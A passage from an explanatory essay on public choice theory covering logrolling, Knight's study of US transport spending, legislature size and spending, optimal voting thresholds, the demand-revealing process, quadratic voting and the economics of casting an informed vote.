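Downs thought that only the first and fifth held in most real democracies. He mainly blamed the third, because citizens usually choose between parties or candidates with whole programmes, not between individual road repairs.

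The numerical example partly supports Downs. If the farmers had to choose between keeping every road at 100 and keeping every road at 384, all would choose 100. But voting on packages does not prevent waste if a package can favour some farmers over others. A candidate who promised to repair 51 roads to 384 and leave out the rest would defeat one who promised 100 for all, since 51 farmers would gain 196 instead of 100. A third candidate could then defeat the second by promising more to two of the 51 and including the 49 outsiders.

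Downs recognised this difficulty when he considered a legislature. Using a model from an unpublished monograph by Tullock, he supposed that 51 per cent of the representatives form a bloc, each relying on 51 per cent of the voters in their district. The bloc then has to please only about 26 per cent of the electorate. Rivals can break up this bloc in the same way as the farmers' coalition. But Downs argued that representatives have a stronger reason than the farmers to prevent this, because a farmer who does badly loses only money, while a representative whose district pays more in taxes than it receives in benefits can lose their seat. He concluded that the legislature would either remain unstable or pass a law against discriminatory spending, requiring the same standard of repair for every road.

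Electoral competition can also encourage vote trading. When all the other representatives trade votes, one who refuses leaves the district paying taxes but getting no road repairs. Voters who judge their representative by local results will prefer one who trades. To get the law Downs describes, voters would have to reward representatives for supporting a general rule, even though each district would still prefer an exception for itself.

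Downs also objected that majority rule is the only rule that gives all voters equal weight. If a measure needs two-thirds support, 34 per cent of voters can block the other 66 per cent, so each opponent counts as much as 1.94 supporters. This is an argument against requiring a larger majority, but it does not show that majorities spend wisely. His other objection was that much public spending, such as that on prisons and mental hospitals, directly benefits very few voters and is meant for the community as a whole. Such measures often pass without logrolling.

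Buchanan and Tullock largely accepted the point about general benefits. In their example of police protection, which benefits everyone and is paid for by a general tax, maximisers and Kantians want much the same thing. Their model applies when the benefits are considerably more concentrated than the costs. They thought it also explained tax exemptions, since each group can trade votes for its own exemption while the general tax rate rises to make up the lost revenue. Taxes that people do not notice make the problem worse, because supporting someone else's project then seems to cost nothing.

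In a 1960 article, "Why the Government Budget Is Too Small in a Democracy", Downs had also argued that voters' ignorance could lead to too little spending. Learning about policy takes time and money, and a single vote is very unlikely to change the result, so most people know little about programmes that do not affect them directly. A party can therefore lose votes by raising taxes for a programme whose benefits few voters notice. Downs added that parties already include policies for minorities with strong preferences in their platforms. Tullock called this implicit logrolling. A person who cares strongly about one issue may vote for the party that supports it, even if they disagree with everything else it proposes.

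Tullock replied to Downs in the same journal in 1961. He accepted that electing representatives does not fit the model, but argued that legislatures do, because their members vote on one measure after another. He and Downs agreed that a law against discriminatory spending was possible, although Downs was more hopeful about it. Tullock rejected the equality argument because, in his view, the problems Black and Arrow had found made the traditional case for majority voting untenable until someone solved them. He also denied having argued that total government spending was too high, since his conclusion applied to the roads and a more general model might not lead to it. A government could therefore spend too much on local projects, as Tullock argued, and too little on programmes whose benefits voters overlook, as Downs argued.

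### Vote trading in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test whether people make the trades that the theory predicts. In *Trading Votes for Votes* (2021), the economists Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey gave participants different stakes in several issues and let them exchange votes before the group decided. They predicted that pairs would trade whenever both gained, until no such trade remained. The final distribution of votes moved towards these stable outcomes, but the individual trades fitted the theory less well. The experiment supports the assumption that people trade when they see an advantage. It does not show that legislatures overspend, which also depends on who pays for the measures and how much they are worth.

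### Evidence from US transport projects

Votes in the US Congress offer a more direct test of how legislators weigh local benefits against shared taxes. Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, studied a 1998 vote in the House of Representatives on an amendment to remove 1,653 transport projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a larger bill. The amendment failed by 337 votes to 79. A federal petrol tax funded most of the projects, so Knight could estimate what each district would receive and pay.

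Districts whose representatives voted to keep the projects were due to receive an average of 21.0 million dollars, compared with 5.7 million for the others. Their estimated tax costs were slightly lower, at 17.9 million against 18.8 million. In Knight's main model, which controlled for district characteristics, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of local spending raised the probability of a vote for the projects by 16 percentage points, and a similar increase in tax costs reduced it by 7 points. The effect of local spending was significant in every version of the analysis, but the effect of taxes was significant only in some, perhaps because Knight had to estimate each district's share of taxes from statewide figures.

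Knight then used the votes to estimate how much spending would have been efficient. For the projects that he could match to a single district, actual spending was 7.5 billion dollars (in 1998 prices) and the efficient amount was 5.0 billion. Districts with a representative on the committee that drew up the bill did particularly well:

| | 72 districts represented on the committee | 344 other districts |
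|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $38.5 million | $13.9 million |
| Efficient spending | $12.5 million | $11.9 million |
| Share of districts that received too much | 90% | 53% |

Knight estimated the total loss at 7.2 billion dollars, or 96 cents for every dollar spent. In an earlier study, the economist Robert Inman had put the loss from federal grants at 17 cents per dollar. Knight suggests that Inman's figure was too low because it relied on national totals, in which overspending in some districts cancels out underspending in others. But Knight's figure may be too high if states or cities paid for projects in the neglected districts. It also depends on the uncertain estimate of how representatives respond to taxes, which he used to convert their votes into dollar values.

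Knight's results support Tullock's claim that shared taxes lead to too much spending overall, but the spending is distributed differently. In Tullock's model of overlapping bargains, every road gets too much repair. Knight estimates that nearly half of the districts outside the committee received too little, and that underspending in such districts accounts for about three quarters of the loss. This looks more like a powerful group favouring its own districts. About 8 per cent of the representatives who voted for the projects had none in their own districts. They may have expected favours in return, but we cannot tell from the vote alone whether they had made a bargain.

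### Legislature size and public spending

Many researchers have tested a related idea, the "law of 1/*n*", which Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen proposed in 1981. They assumed that each of *n* legislators chooses the spending for their own district and that the others approve it. Each district pays only 1/*n* of the cost, so legislators ask for more as their number grows, and larger legislatures should therefore spend more.

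Tullock's model implies a weaker effect. A farmer has to pay for the roads of a majority, which is always slightly more than half, however many farmers there are. In the square-root example, three farmers would repair each road to level 225, 11 farmers to 336 and 101 farmers to 392, and no township would go above 400. Beyond a few dozen farmers, adding more makes almost no difference. Evidence against the law of 1/*n* would therefore count against the idea that legislators approve all of one another's requests, but not necessarily against Tullock's model.

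Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 30 studies in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*. They compared several measures of legislature size and spending, and could not distinguish the average effect from zero in any comparison. Across the 16 studies of lower-house size and spending per person, the estimated average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.30. Results varied widely between studies. They found some support for the law in single-chamber legislatures and upper houses.

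Places with large legislatures may differ from others in other ways that affect spending. Some studies deal with this by using laws that tie the number of seats to population. A town just above a legal threshold gets a larger council than an otherwise similar town just below it. All four studies of this kind in the meta-analysis found that larger legislatures spent less. One of them, *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2011), suggests that more legislators may be better able to control officials who want bigger budgets.

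Other studies that use such thresholds have found the opposite. *Government Spending and Legislative Organization*, which covers 2,056 Bavarian municipalities over 21 years and was not in the meta-analysis, found that larger councils spent more, mainly on current expenses. François, Jaaidane and Larribeau (2025), in *Legislature Size does Matter for Public Spending*, also found that larger councils raised spending. They used both population thresholds and a 2014 reform that cut councils in the smallest French municipalities from nine members to seven.

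Research on Brazilian cities is divided too. Schneider and Veras (2023), in *Do bigger legislatures lead to bigger government?*, found that larger councils spent more on social services and on running the council, and raised local taxes to pay for part of it. Britto and Fiorin, in *Corruption and Legislature Size*, found that an additional councillor did not change the size of the budget but increased the corruption that federal auditors detected.

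Even where larger councils do spend more, the extra spending may be worthwhile. *Legislature size and welfare*, another study of Brazilian councils, found that additional councillors improved public services. ParliLinc's *Does Legislature Size Impact Public Service Provision?* reports that one more councillor reduced infant mortality by about 2 deaths per 1,000 births and increased primary school enrolment without lowering school quality. The model behind the study predicts that new councillors increase public services if they are allied with the mayor, but reduce them if they belong to the opposition, because agreement becomes harder.

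## How large a majority to require, and whether to charge for votes

In Tullock's township, 51 farmers can make the other 49 pay for their roads. A rule requiring 80 votes would leave only 20 people to exploit, but getting 80 farmers to agree would take longer. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock turned this trade-off into a general theory of voting rules. Tullock later worked on a different remedy, which takes into account how strongly people feel by charging them when their votes change the result.

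### External cost and decision cost

Suppose a group has *N* members, and any *K* of them can act for the whole group. In the chapter on constitutions that Econlib reproduces, Buchanan and Tullock ask which value of *K* a member would choose for a given kind of decision. The best *K* minimizes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*), where *C*(*K*) is the expected external cost of unwelcome decisions and *D*(*K*) is the expected decision cost of reaching agreement, both in present value.

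External cost is highest when *K* is 1. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to his or her own street and charge them to all the taxpayers. This would be worse for most people than a dictatorship over roads, since a single commissioner would order fewer repairs than the residents would. As *K* rises, each member expects fewer decisions to go against them. At unanimity the external cost is zero, because each member can veto anything that would harm them.

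Under a unanimity rule, a group can still pass measures that directly benefit only some of its members. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, that those who gain can compensate those who lose. If a factory's smoke does more damage than a filter would cost, the neighbours can pay for the filter and both sides will agree. Without bargaining costs, a rational person would therefore always choose unanimity.

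Decision cost rises with *K*, slowly at first and then steeply. When a rule requires only some of the members to agree, the others can replace anyone who asks too much for their support. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter on decision costs, also on Econlib, illustrates the difference with a rule from some American towns, where a change in a property's permitted use fails if 20 per cent of the nearby owners object. A stubborn owner will probably accept modest compensation, for fear that too few neighbours will join the protest. If every owner had to consent, the same person could demand far more.

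For the same reason, finding 51 supporters among 100 people is easier than getting every member of a fixed committee of 51 to agree.

### A numerical example

The following formulas are an illustration, not Buchanan and Tullock's own. In a group of 100, let the external cost be (100 − *K*)²/100 and the decision cost *K*²/200:

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
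| 1 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| 25 | 56.3 | 3.1 | 59.4 |
| 49 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 38.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 51 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 37.0 |
| 67 | 10.9 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The best rule requires 67 votes. If decision costs rose more steeply near unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, the rules in the last rows would be even less attractive.

The step from 50 votes to 51 lowers the external cost by 1.0 and raises the decision cost by 0.5, almost exactly as the step from 49 to 50 does. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that 51 per cent "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent". Simple majority would be generally best only if one of the cost curves had a sharp kink at the midpoint, and they think defenders of simple majority should have to show that there is one.

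The best rule also depends on what the group is deciding. In the example, it would require 90 votes if the external cost were four and a half times as high, or 40 if the decision cost were three times as high instead. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect a rational constitution to contain several voting rules. They suggest near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property, and smaller majorities for everyday business. They also expect larger groups to choose smaller majorities, because getting 501 people out of 1,000 to agree takes more effort than getting 51 out of 100.

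A group may also do better by leaving a matter to private decisions. If doing so would cost each member 40 in the example, collective decisions are worthwhile only under a rule that requires between 46 and 87 votes. If it would cost each member only 30, no voting rule would be worthwhile.

Changing who pays can also reduce the need for a large majority. If people who benefit from a measure have to pay for it, they have less to gain by outvoting everyone else. Buchanan and Tullock therefore regard user charges and taxes linked to benefits as substitutes for stricter voting rules.

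### Are the curves right?

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves from general reasoning rather than from a model of how people vote. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, simulated the votes. In one case, they split 100 people into groups of 35, 30 and 35. The first group tended to lose from a proposal, the second to break even, and the third to gain as much as the first lost. People could misjudge their own interests.

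As the number of votes required rose, the external cost for a typical member stayed roughly level up to 45 votes, dropped sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero after that. A group this evenly divided rarely gives a proposal much more than 55 votes, so requiring more than that adds almost no protection. Even someone who cared only about external cost would have no particular reason to insist on unanimity.

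A stricter rule can also lead to worse outcomes. Dougherty and colleagues considered a series of proposals that increasingly favoured some groups at the expense of others. A low threshold let an early, fairly mild proposal pass, while a medium one delayed agreement until the proposals had become more harmful. In another case, one group consistently misjudged its interests, and requiring a very large majority blocked measures that would have benefited everyone.

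There may be no single best rule between the extremes. Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that Buchanan and Tullock's result depends on the curvature of the cost functions. The total cost in the numerical example is convex, so it falls to a single lowest point and then rises. If it curved the other way, its lowest point would lie at one end, and the best rule would be either unanimity or letting anyone act alone.

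### Contradictory measures

Mueller gave a reason for the missing kink. Suppose a group of 100 requires only 40 votes to pass a measure. As Dougherty and colleagues retell the argument, 43 members could vote to raise taxes for street repairs, and 45 could then vote to cancel them. Both measures pass, and the group can go back and forth indefinitely. With a threshold above one half, this cannot happen unless somebody changes sides. Mueller therefore added a fixed amount to the decision cost of every rule that requires half of the votes or fewer.

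In the version of the example where 40 votes is best, the total cost is 60 at 40 votes and about 63 at 51. If the risk of contradictory decisions adds more than about 3 to the cost of thresholds below 51, simple majority becomes the best rule. This risk can explain why groups use simple majority for many matters that would otherwise need fewer votes, but it gives no reason to prefer 51 votes to 67 where external costs are high. In a separate argument based on majority cycles, Mueller put the lowest total cost at around 64 per cent.

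A low threshold produces contradictions only if the same small number of votes can both pass a measure and repeal it. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can accept a case, for example, but as Dougherty and colleagues note, the other five cannot then reverse that decision.

### The Rae–Taylor theorem

The political scientist Douglas Rae gave a different argument for setting the threshold at one half. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, he asked how many members should have to agree before a policy binds everyone. He imagined a person who wants the group's decisions to match his or her own views as often as possible but does not know what issues will come up. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved Rae's conjecture that no other rule serves this person as well as simple majority.

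The proof is simple. If *y* of *n* members favour a measure, passing it satisfies *y* members and rejecting it satisfies *n* − *y*. Simple majority always satisfies the larger number, so no other rule can satisfy more members on any issue. If members have no reason to expect to be on one side more often than anyone else, each member's chance of getting their way equals the average share of members who are satisfied. Simple majority maximises this share, so it is the best rule for each member.

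For example, suppose five members are each equally likely to support or oppose any measure, independently of the others:

| Votes required | Chance that a given member gets his or her way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 53.1% |

The theorem treats all disappointments as equally bad. Losing a measure one wanted counts for as much as suffering one that one opposed. Suppose instead that each supporter gains *g* from a measure and each opponent loses *l*. The group then gains in total only if *yg* is greater than (*n* − *y*)*l*, or

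*y*/*n* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

The threshold is one half when supporters gain as much as opponents lose, and two-thirds when opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain. So a person who expects unwanted measures to do more harm than wanted measures do good has a reason to choose a larger majority.

Simple majority can do badly when people's stakes are related to how others vote, even if the average stakes are equal. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compared it with other rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to lie. They found that majority rule maximises everyone's expected benefit in many settings, but that another rule can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. For an extreme example, suppose three people always split two to one, and getting their way is worth 10 to each member of the majority and 50 to the person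 in the minority. Majority voting produces a total benefit of 20 each time, while tossing a coin produces 35 on average. If each person is equally likely to be in the minority, all three should prefer the coin.

### The status quo and the choice of rules

Requiring more than a simple majority favours the status quo, which violates May's neutrality condition. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, observe that this bias comes from treating the two sides differently. A symmetrical rule would require the same special majority to reject a measure as to adopt it, but often neither side would reach that majority and the rule would give no verdict. A legislature that reaches no verdict usually leaves the existing law in place.

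In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae criticised the ideal of unanimous consent for a related reason. Doing nothing is also a decision, and when people disagree, somebody must live with a result they did not choose. If a factory is already polluting a town, a unanimity rule lets the owner veto any restriction. The residents can pay for a filter, as Buchanan and Tullock suggest, but then the people who suffer from the smoke also have to pay to stop it.

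Requiring a large majority can make harmful measures hard to repeal. Under a 75-vote rule, 25 people who lost from a measure would have to persuade 50 of its 75 supporters to repeal it, whereas the 49 outsiders in the township needed only two more votes.

Buchanan and Tullock reply that blocking a decision is different from ruling. Suppose 100 people on a hayride reach a fork in the road, and 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If a decision requires 75 votes, the group stops until it finds a compromise. The 26 haven't got their way, because the group hasn't gone left either. Buchanan and Tullock still count the delay as a loss, since their decision cost includes the value of bargains that people never make.

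Buchanan and Tullock's main answer is that someone choosing a voting rule for many future decisions does not know which side they will be on. They may want to change the status quo on one issue and defend it on the next, so a rule that protects the status quo does not clearly favour anyone. Each person need only compare what they expect to lose when outvoted with what they expect to gain when they win. Because everyone is in much the same position, Buchanan and Tullock think the group could agree unanimously to make later decisions by less than unanimity. They compare this with players choosing the rules of a game before they know what cards they will hold.

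This answer works only if people are uncertain. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their theory has little relevance to a society divided into lasting racial, religious or class blocs, one of which is already dominant. Members of that bloc would know they were likely to win under simple majority. They would have no selfish reason to accept a stricter rule, even though minorities in such a society are the ones that most need protection.

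Uncertainty alone does not favour large majorities. Rae's voter is just as uncertain as Buchanan and Tullock's, but chooses simple majority. The two voters disagree about how bad it is for an unwanted measure to pass compared with a wanted one failing, which people would have to judge separately for each kind of decision.

### Charging voters who change the result

No voting threshold can fully account for differences in how strongly voters feel. Suppose two voters would each gain 10 from a measure and a third would lose 50. Majority rule would pass it, although the group would lose 30 overall. A unanimity rule would block it, but would also block a measure from which two voters would each gain 50 and the third would lose 10, although the group would gain 90. Both measures get two votes to one, so a rule that only counts votes must treat them the same way.

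Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explained how a method they called the demand-revealing process could use the missing information. Each voter reports how much money their preferred outcome is worth to them. The group adds up the reports on each side and chooses the outcome with the larger total. Anyone whose report changes the result pays the net loss that the change causes the other voters, as measured by those voters' reports.

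With honest reports, the example works as follows:

| | Report for the measure | Report against it | Result without this voter | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | | fails, 10 to 50 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | | fails, 10 to 50 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | | 50 | passes, 20 to 0 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | | 20 |

The measure fails. Voter 3 pays 20 to avoid a loss of 50, and so ends up 30 better off than if the measure had passed.

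Several economists developed the method separately. William Vickrey described a similar payment scheme for private goods in 1961. Edward Clarke, then a doctoral student, applied the idea to public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves discovered it independently. Tullock published Clarke's paper as editor of *Public Choice*. Tideman (2013) writes in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* that Tullock did not understand the paper when he accepted it, but thought it would be important if it was right.

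### Why honesty pays

A voter's report affects the result, but the charge depends only on what the others report. Voter 3 can block the measure for a charge of 20 by reporting any amount above 20, so reporting 30 instead of 50 would change nothing. If voter 3 reported 15, the measure would pass, and voter 3 would lose 50 instead of paying 20.

Exaggerating does not help either. Voter 1 could get the measure passed by reporting 45, which would raise the total in favour to 55. But without voter 1 the measure would fail by 10 to 50, so voter 1 would pay 40 for a gain of only 10.

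More generally, suppose that changing the result to the one a voter prefers is worth *v* to that voter and would cost the other voters a net total of *c*. The voter can pay *c* for the change, or pay nothing and leave the result alone. The change is worth buying if *v* is greater than *c*, and reporting *v* buys it in exactly those cases. An honest report is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the other voters do.

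The same method works with more than two options. Tideman and Tullock give an example in which the voters' rankings form the three-voter cycle:

| | A | B | C | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

Pairwise majority voting has no winner here, but the process chooses A because A has the highest total. Without voter 1, C would win with 70 to A's 40, so voter 1 pays the difference of 30. Without voter 3, B would beat A by 80 to 50, so voter 3 also pays 30. Voter 2 does not change the result, so pays nothing.

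Adding up money values cannot produce a cycle if each voter gives one value for each option. Tideman and Tullock show that cycles can occur if voters value each pair separately. One voter might pay 22 to have B instead of C and 32 to have A instead of B, but only 50 to have A instead of C, because paying the first 22 would leave less to spend on the rest. Suppose a second voter would pay 31 for B over A, 21 for C over B and 51 for C over A. The group would then choose A over B by 32 to 31, B over C by 22 to 21 and C over A by 51 to 50. Tideman and Tullock therefore require each voter to value all the options on one scale, even though this can slightly misrepresent what the voter would pay.

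The process escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses more than the voters' rankings. It can also set quantities, such as the size of a public budget. Each voter is assigned a share of the cost and reports how much they would value another unit of spending at each budget level. The group increases spending until the combined value of another unit no longer exceeds its cost. Each voter then pays their share, plus a charge for any loss their report causes the others by moving the budget up or down.

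### Waste, collusion and wealth

The charges create a surplus that the group must not spend on its own voters. If the three voters in the first example shared voter 3's payment equally, voter 1 would gain by reporting 39 instead of 10. The measure would still fail, by 49 to 50, but voter 3 would have to pay 49, which would raise voter 1's share from about 7 to about 16.

Throwing the money away keeps the reports honest but reduces the benefit of a better decision. The group avoids a total loss of 30 by rejecting the measure, but it loses the 20 that voter 3 pays, so it is only 10 better off than under majority voting. Tideman and Tullock suggested giving the money to people outside the group, or having two communities exchange their surpluses. They expected the problem to disappear in large groups, where one person seldom changes the result much. They estimated that the charges would total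 about 2,000 dollars, or a thousandth of a cent per person, if Americans used the process to set the annual federal budget.

Groups of voters can also cheat together. If voters 1 and 2 agree to report 60 each, the measure passes by 120 to 50. It would still pass by 60 to 50 with either one's report removed, so neither pays anything. Voter 3 loses 50, just as under majority voting. The plan carries some risk, because if voter 2 went back to an honest report of 10, the measure would still pass but voter 1 would owe 40. Tideman and Tullock accept that coalitions can distort the results, though they suspect that most voting methods are more vulnerable.

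Wealth is a more basic difficulty, because the process measures intensity by what people will pay. If voter 3 had only 15 to spend, the measure would pass by 20 to 15, even if it did voter 3 the same harm. Tideman and Tullock claim only that the process is efficient for a given distribution of wealth. They also admit that a group could use it to take someone's house for a park, if the others reported a larger gain than the owner's loss. The process cannot simply compensate people who lose, because they would then exaggerate their losses. Tideman and Tullock instead propose constitutional limits on what the group may decide, which majority voting also needs.

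*An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983) reports a trial in which groups of 10 to 60 people used the process without much difficulty, although it took some time. The result differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions. These changes raised efficiency by only 2.25 per cent of the net benefit at stake, which suggests that majorities usually chose the more valuable option anyway. The gain might be larger in a legislature dealing with local projects, where a few people often have much more at stake than the rest. Many participants liked expressing how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

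### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a more recent way of charging voters for expressing stronger preferences. Voters can buy as many votes as they like, but *v* votes cost *v*², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace its development from the work of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

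To see why the price is quadratic, suppose each additional vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, and winning is worth *u* to the voter. An extra vote is then worth *pu*. When a voter already has *v* votes, buying slightly more costs about 2*v* per vote, so the voter stops when

2*v* = *pu*, or *v* = *pu*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes. If two voters would each gain 10 from a measure and a third would lose 50, the supporters would buy 5*p* votes each and the opponent 25*p*, so the measure would fail. If every vote had the same fixed price, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would also want the next one, and the keenest or richest voters could buy the election.

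The assumption about *p* is unrealistic for three voters but more reasonable for a large electorate. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that, when voters' stakes are independent and come from the same distribution, quadratic voting loses an expected share of the possible benefit that approaches zero as the electorate grows. The demand-revealing process has a stronger result, since honesty is best for any number of voters and whatever they believe about each other. But quadratic voting can return the money to the voters, because in a large group each person gets back only a tiny share of their own payment.

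Collusion remains a problem. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but two people who buy five each pay only 50 between them. Wealth also matters as long as people pay with money, so some versions give everybody the same number of credits to spend across several issues. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used credits in 2019 to rank bills that were competing for funds. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested a simplified version with Californians, using four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot. It let minorities with strong views win some of the votes, and the estimated total benefit was higher than under majority voting. But with equal credits, voters can only show which issues matter most to them, so a person who cares deeply about every issue has no more influence than one who cares little about any of them.

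## The cost of casting an informed vote

Black's theorem and the models that followed it mostly assume that people vote and know which outcome they prefer. But voting and becoming informed take time and effort, and Downs and Tullock argued that in a large electorate these usually outweigh the benefit a voter can expect.

### What one vote is worth

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, supposed that each citizen estimates the benefits he or she would get under each party and votes for the party that offers more. The difference is what the voter has at stake, but a vote secures it only if that vote changes the result. Tullock took up the calculation in *Toward a Mathematics of Politics* (1967) and allowed for voters who misjudge which side is better for them. The expected payoff from voting, compared with staying at home, is then

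*pBa* − *v* − *i*

where *B* is the benefit of the better side winning, *p* the chance that one vote decides the result, *a* the accuracy of the voter's judgement, *v* the cost of going to vote and *i* the cost of becoming informed.

Accuracy matters because a deciding vote for the wrong side does as much harm as one for the right side does good. A deciding voter gains *B* with probability *q*, the chance of picking the better side, and otherwise loses *B*, so accuracy is *a* = 2*q* − 1. It is 0 for a voter who tosses a coin and 1 for a voter who is always right.

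Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, considers a person who would gain 10,000 dollars if the right party won and who loses 20 dollars' worth of time by voting. In a constituency with a million other voters, he puts the chance of deciding the result at 1 in 80,000. Suppose also that 50 dollars' worth of study would raise this person's chance of picking the better side from 60 to 90 per cent, so that accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The payoffs in dollars are very different from those in a committee of five whose other members are equally likely to vote either way:

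| | Committee of five | A million other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding | 3 in 16 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Vote without studying | 355 | −19.98 |
| Study, then vote | 1,430 | −69.90 |

The committee member should study and vote, but the citizen should do so only if the stake is enormous. Even if the citizen had perfect judgement at no cost, the right result would have to be worth 1.6 million dollars to justify the trip to the polls.

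### The chance of deciding an election

With an even number of other voters, one more vote matters only if the others tie. If a coin toss would otherwise break the tie, that vote turns a 50% chance of winning into a certainty, so Usher counts the chance that one vote decides the outcome as half the chance of a tie. With an odd number of other voters, one more vote can turn a defeat by one into a tie, which gives almost the same answer.

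Suppose there are *N* other voters and each is equally likely to support either side. The chance of an exact tie is approximately

√(2/(π*N*)).

For 10,000 voters who are each equally likely to favour either side, the chance of a tie is 0.8 per cent. If each voter favours one side with probability *s*, that chance is multiplied by (4*s*(1 − *s*))^(*N*/2), where *N* is the number of voters. When *s* is 0.51, this factor is 0.9996 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.135, so the chance of a tie falls to 0.1 per cent.

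| Chance that each voter favours the leading side | Tie among 10,000 | Tie among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80% | 0.08% |
| 50.1% | 0.78% | 0.01% |
| 51% | 0.11% | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

Owen and Grofman (1984), in *To vote or not to vote*, describe how the chance of a tie depends on the number of voters and the leading side's advantage. In an evenly balanced electorate, the chance falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters make a tie ten times less likely. But the chance falls exponentially with the square of the leading side's advantage, and in a large electorate even a small lead makes a tie practically impossible.

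These figures assume that the voter knows the exact probability with which everyone else will support each side, which nobody does in practice. Usher's estimate of 1 in 80,000 comes from the simpler assumption that one party will get between 48 and 52 per cent of a million votes and that every result in this range is equally likely. There are 40,000 such results, one of which is a tie. Under this assumption the chance is inversely proportional to the number of voters rather than to the square root of that number, but a slight expected lead no longer reduces it to nothing.

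The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple, safe lower limit on the chance that one vote decides the election, for readers who distrust statistical models. It rests on a still weaker assumption, that results become less likely the further they lie from the expected one. A tie is then at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about *N*/2 such results, so if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the chance that one vote decides the election is at least 0.1/*N*. Ord's message proposing the limit appears in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024).

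In a national election, a vote changes the result only if it decides its district and the district decides the country. Owen and Grofman multiply a 1 in 3,000 chance of deciding California by a 1 in 7 chance that California decides the presidency, which gives 1 in 21,000. They call both numbers wildly optimistic because the calculations treat every voter as a coin toss. In *Why it can be rational to vote* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman estimates that in a reasonably close US national election with 100 million voters, a vote's chance of deciding the result is at best 1 in a million in a battleground district and much lower elsewhere.

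Gelman nevertheless thinks voting can be rational, because the result affects 300 million people. If the better side would improve the average American's life by the equivalent of 50 dollars, the total benefit is 15 billion dollars, and a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth 15,000 dollars. The voter's own share of that is a two-hundredth of a cent. Downs and Tullock's calculation therefore shows that voting is seldom worthwhile for a selfish person, but not that it is pointless for someone who cares about the whole country.

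However, the same multiplication applies to the value of information. For Gelman's public-spirited voter, raising accuracy from 0.2 to 0.8 would be worth 9,000 dollars to the country, enough to justify days of study. If people voted mainly out of concern for others, we would expect them to know much more about politics than they do.

### Rational ignorance

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that people should gather information only as long as the next piece is worth more than what they give up to get it. Some information takes no extra effort, such as what people hear from friends or on the radio while driving to work. The value of any further political information is the gain from voting correctly instead of incorrectly, multiplied by the tiny chance that the vote affects the outcome. Downs concluded that it is rational for most citizens to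 stay ignorant of politics.

Downs accepted that some people have reason to become informed because they enjoy following politics, expect an extremely close result, want to persuade other voters, or need the knowledge to lobby the government. Everyone else faces a collective problem. If most voters were well informed, the government would have to serve their interests, and every citizen would benefit, even those who had not studied. If most are ignorant, one person's study achieves nothing. People solve similar problems by making taxes compulsory, but Downs saw no way to compel citizens to be informed, because people cannot agree on what each citizen ought to know and it is hard to measure whether they know it.

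In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), Tullock writes that voters put much less energy into choosing well than they would when buying a car, whose faults they alone would have to put up with. A candidate therefore has to appeal to what voters believe about a policy, even if the policy would harm them.

The evidence on political knowledge fits this account. The legal scholar Ilya Somin writes in Cato Unbound that Americans' political knowledge has stayed at about the same low level for decades, although education has improved and the internet has made information far easier to get. If access to information were the main obstacle, knowledge should have risen. But reading and remembering still take time, and the benefit of doing so just to cast a better vote remains close to zero. Political scientists gave little attention to Tullock's contribution to this subject.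 Munger and Vanberg (2016), in *Gordon Tullock as a political scientist*, searched three leading political science journals and found about 1,000 citations of Downs's book but none of Tullock's "Political Ignorance".

### How abstention and ignorance distort majority decisions

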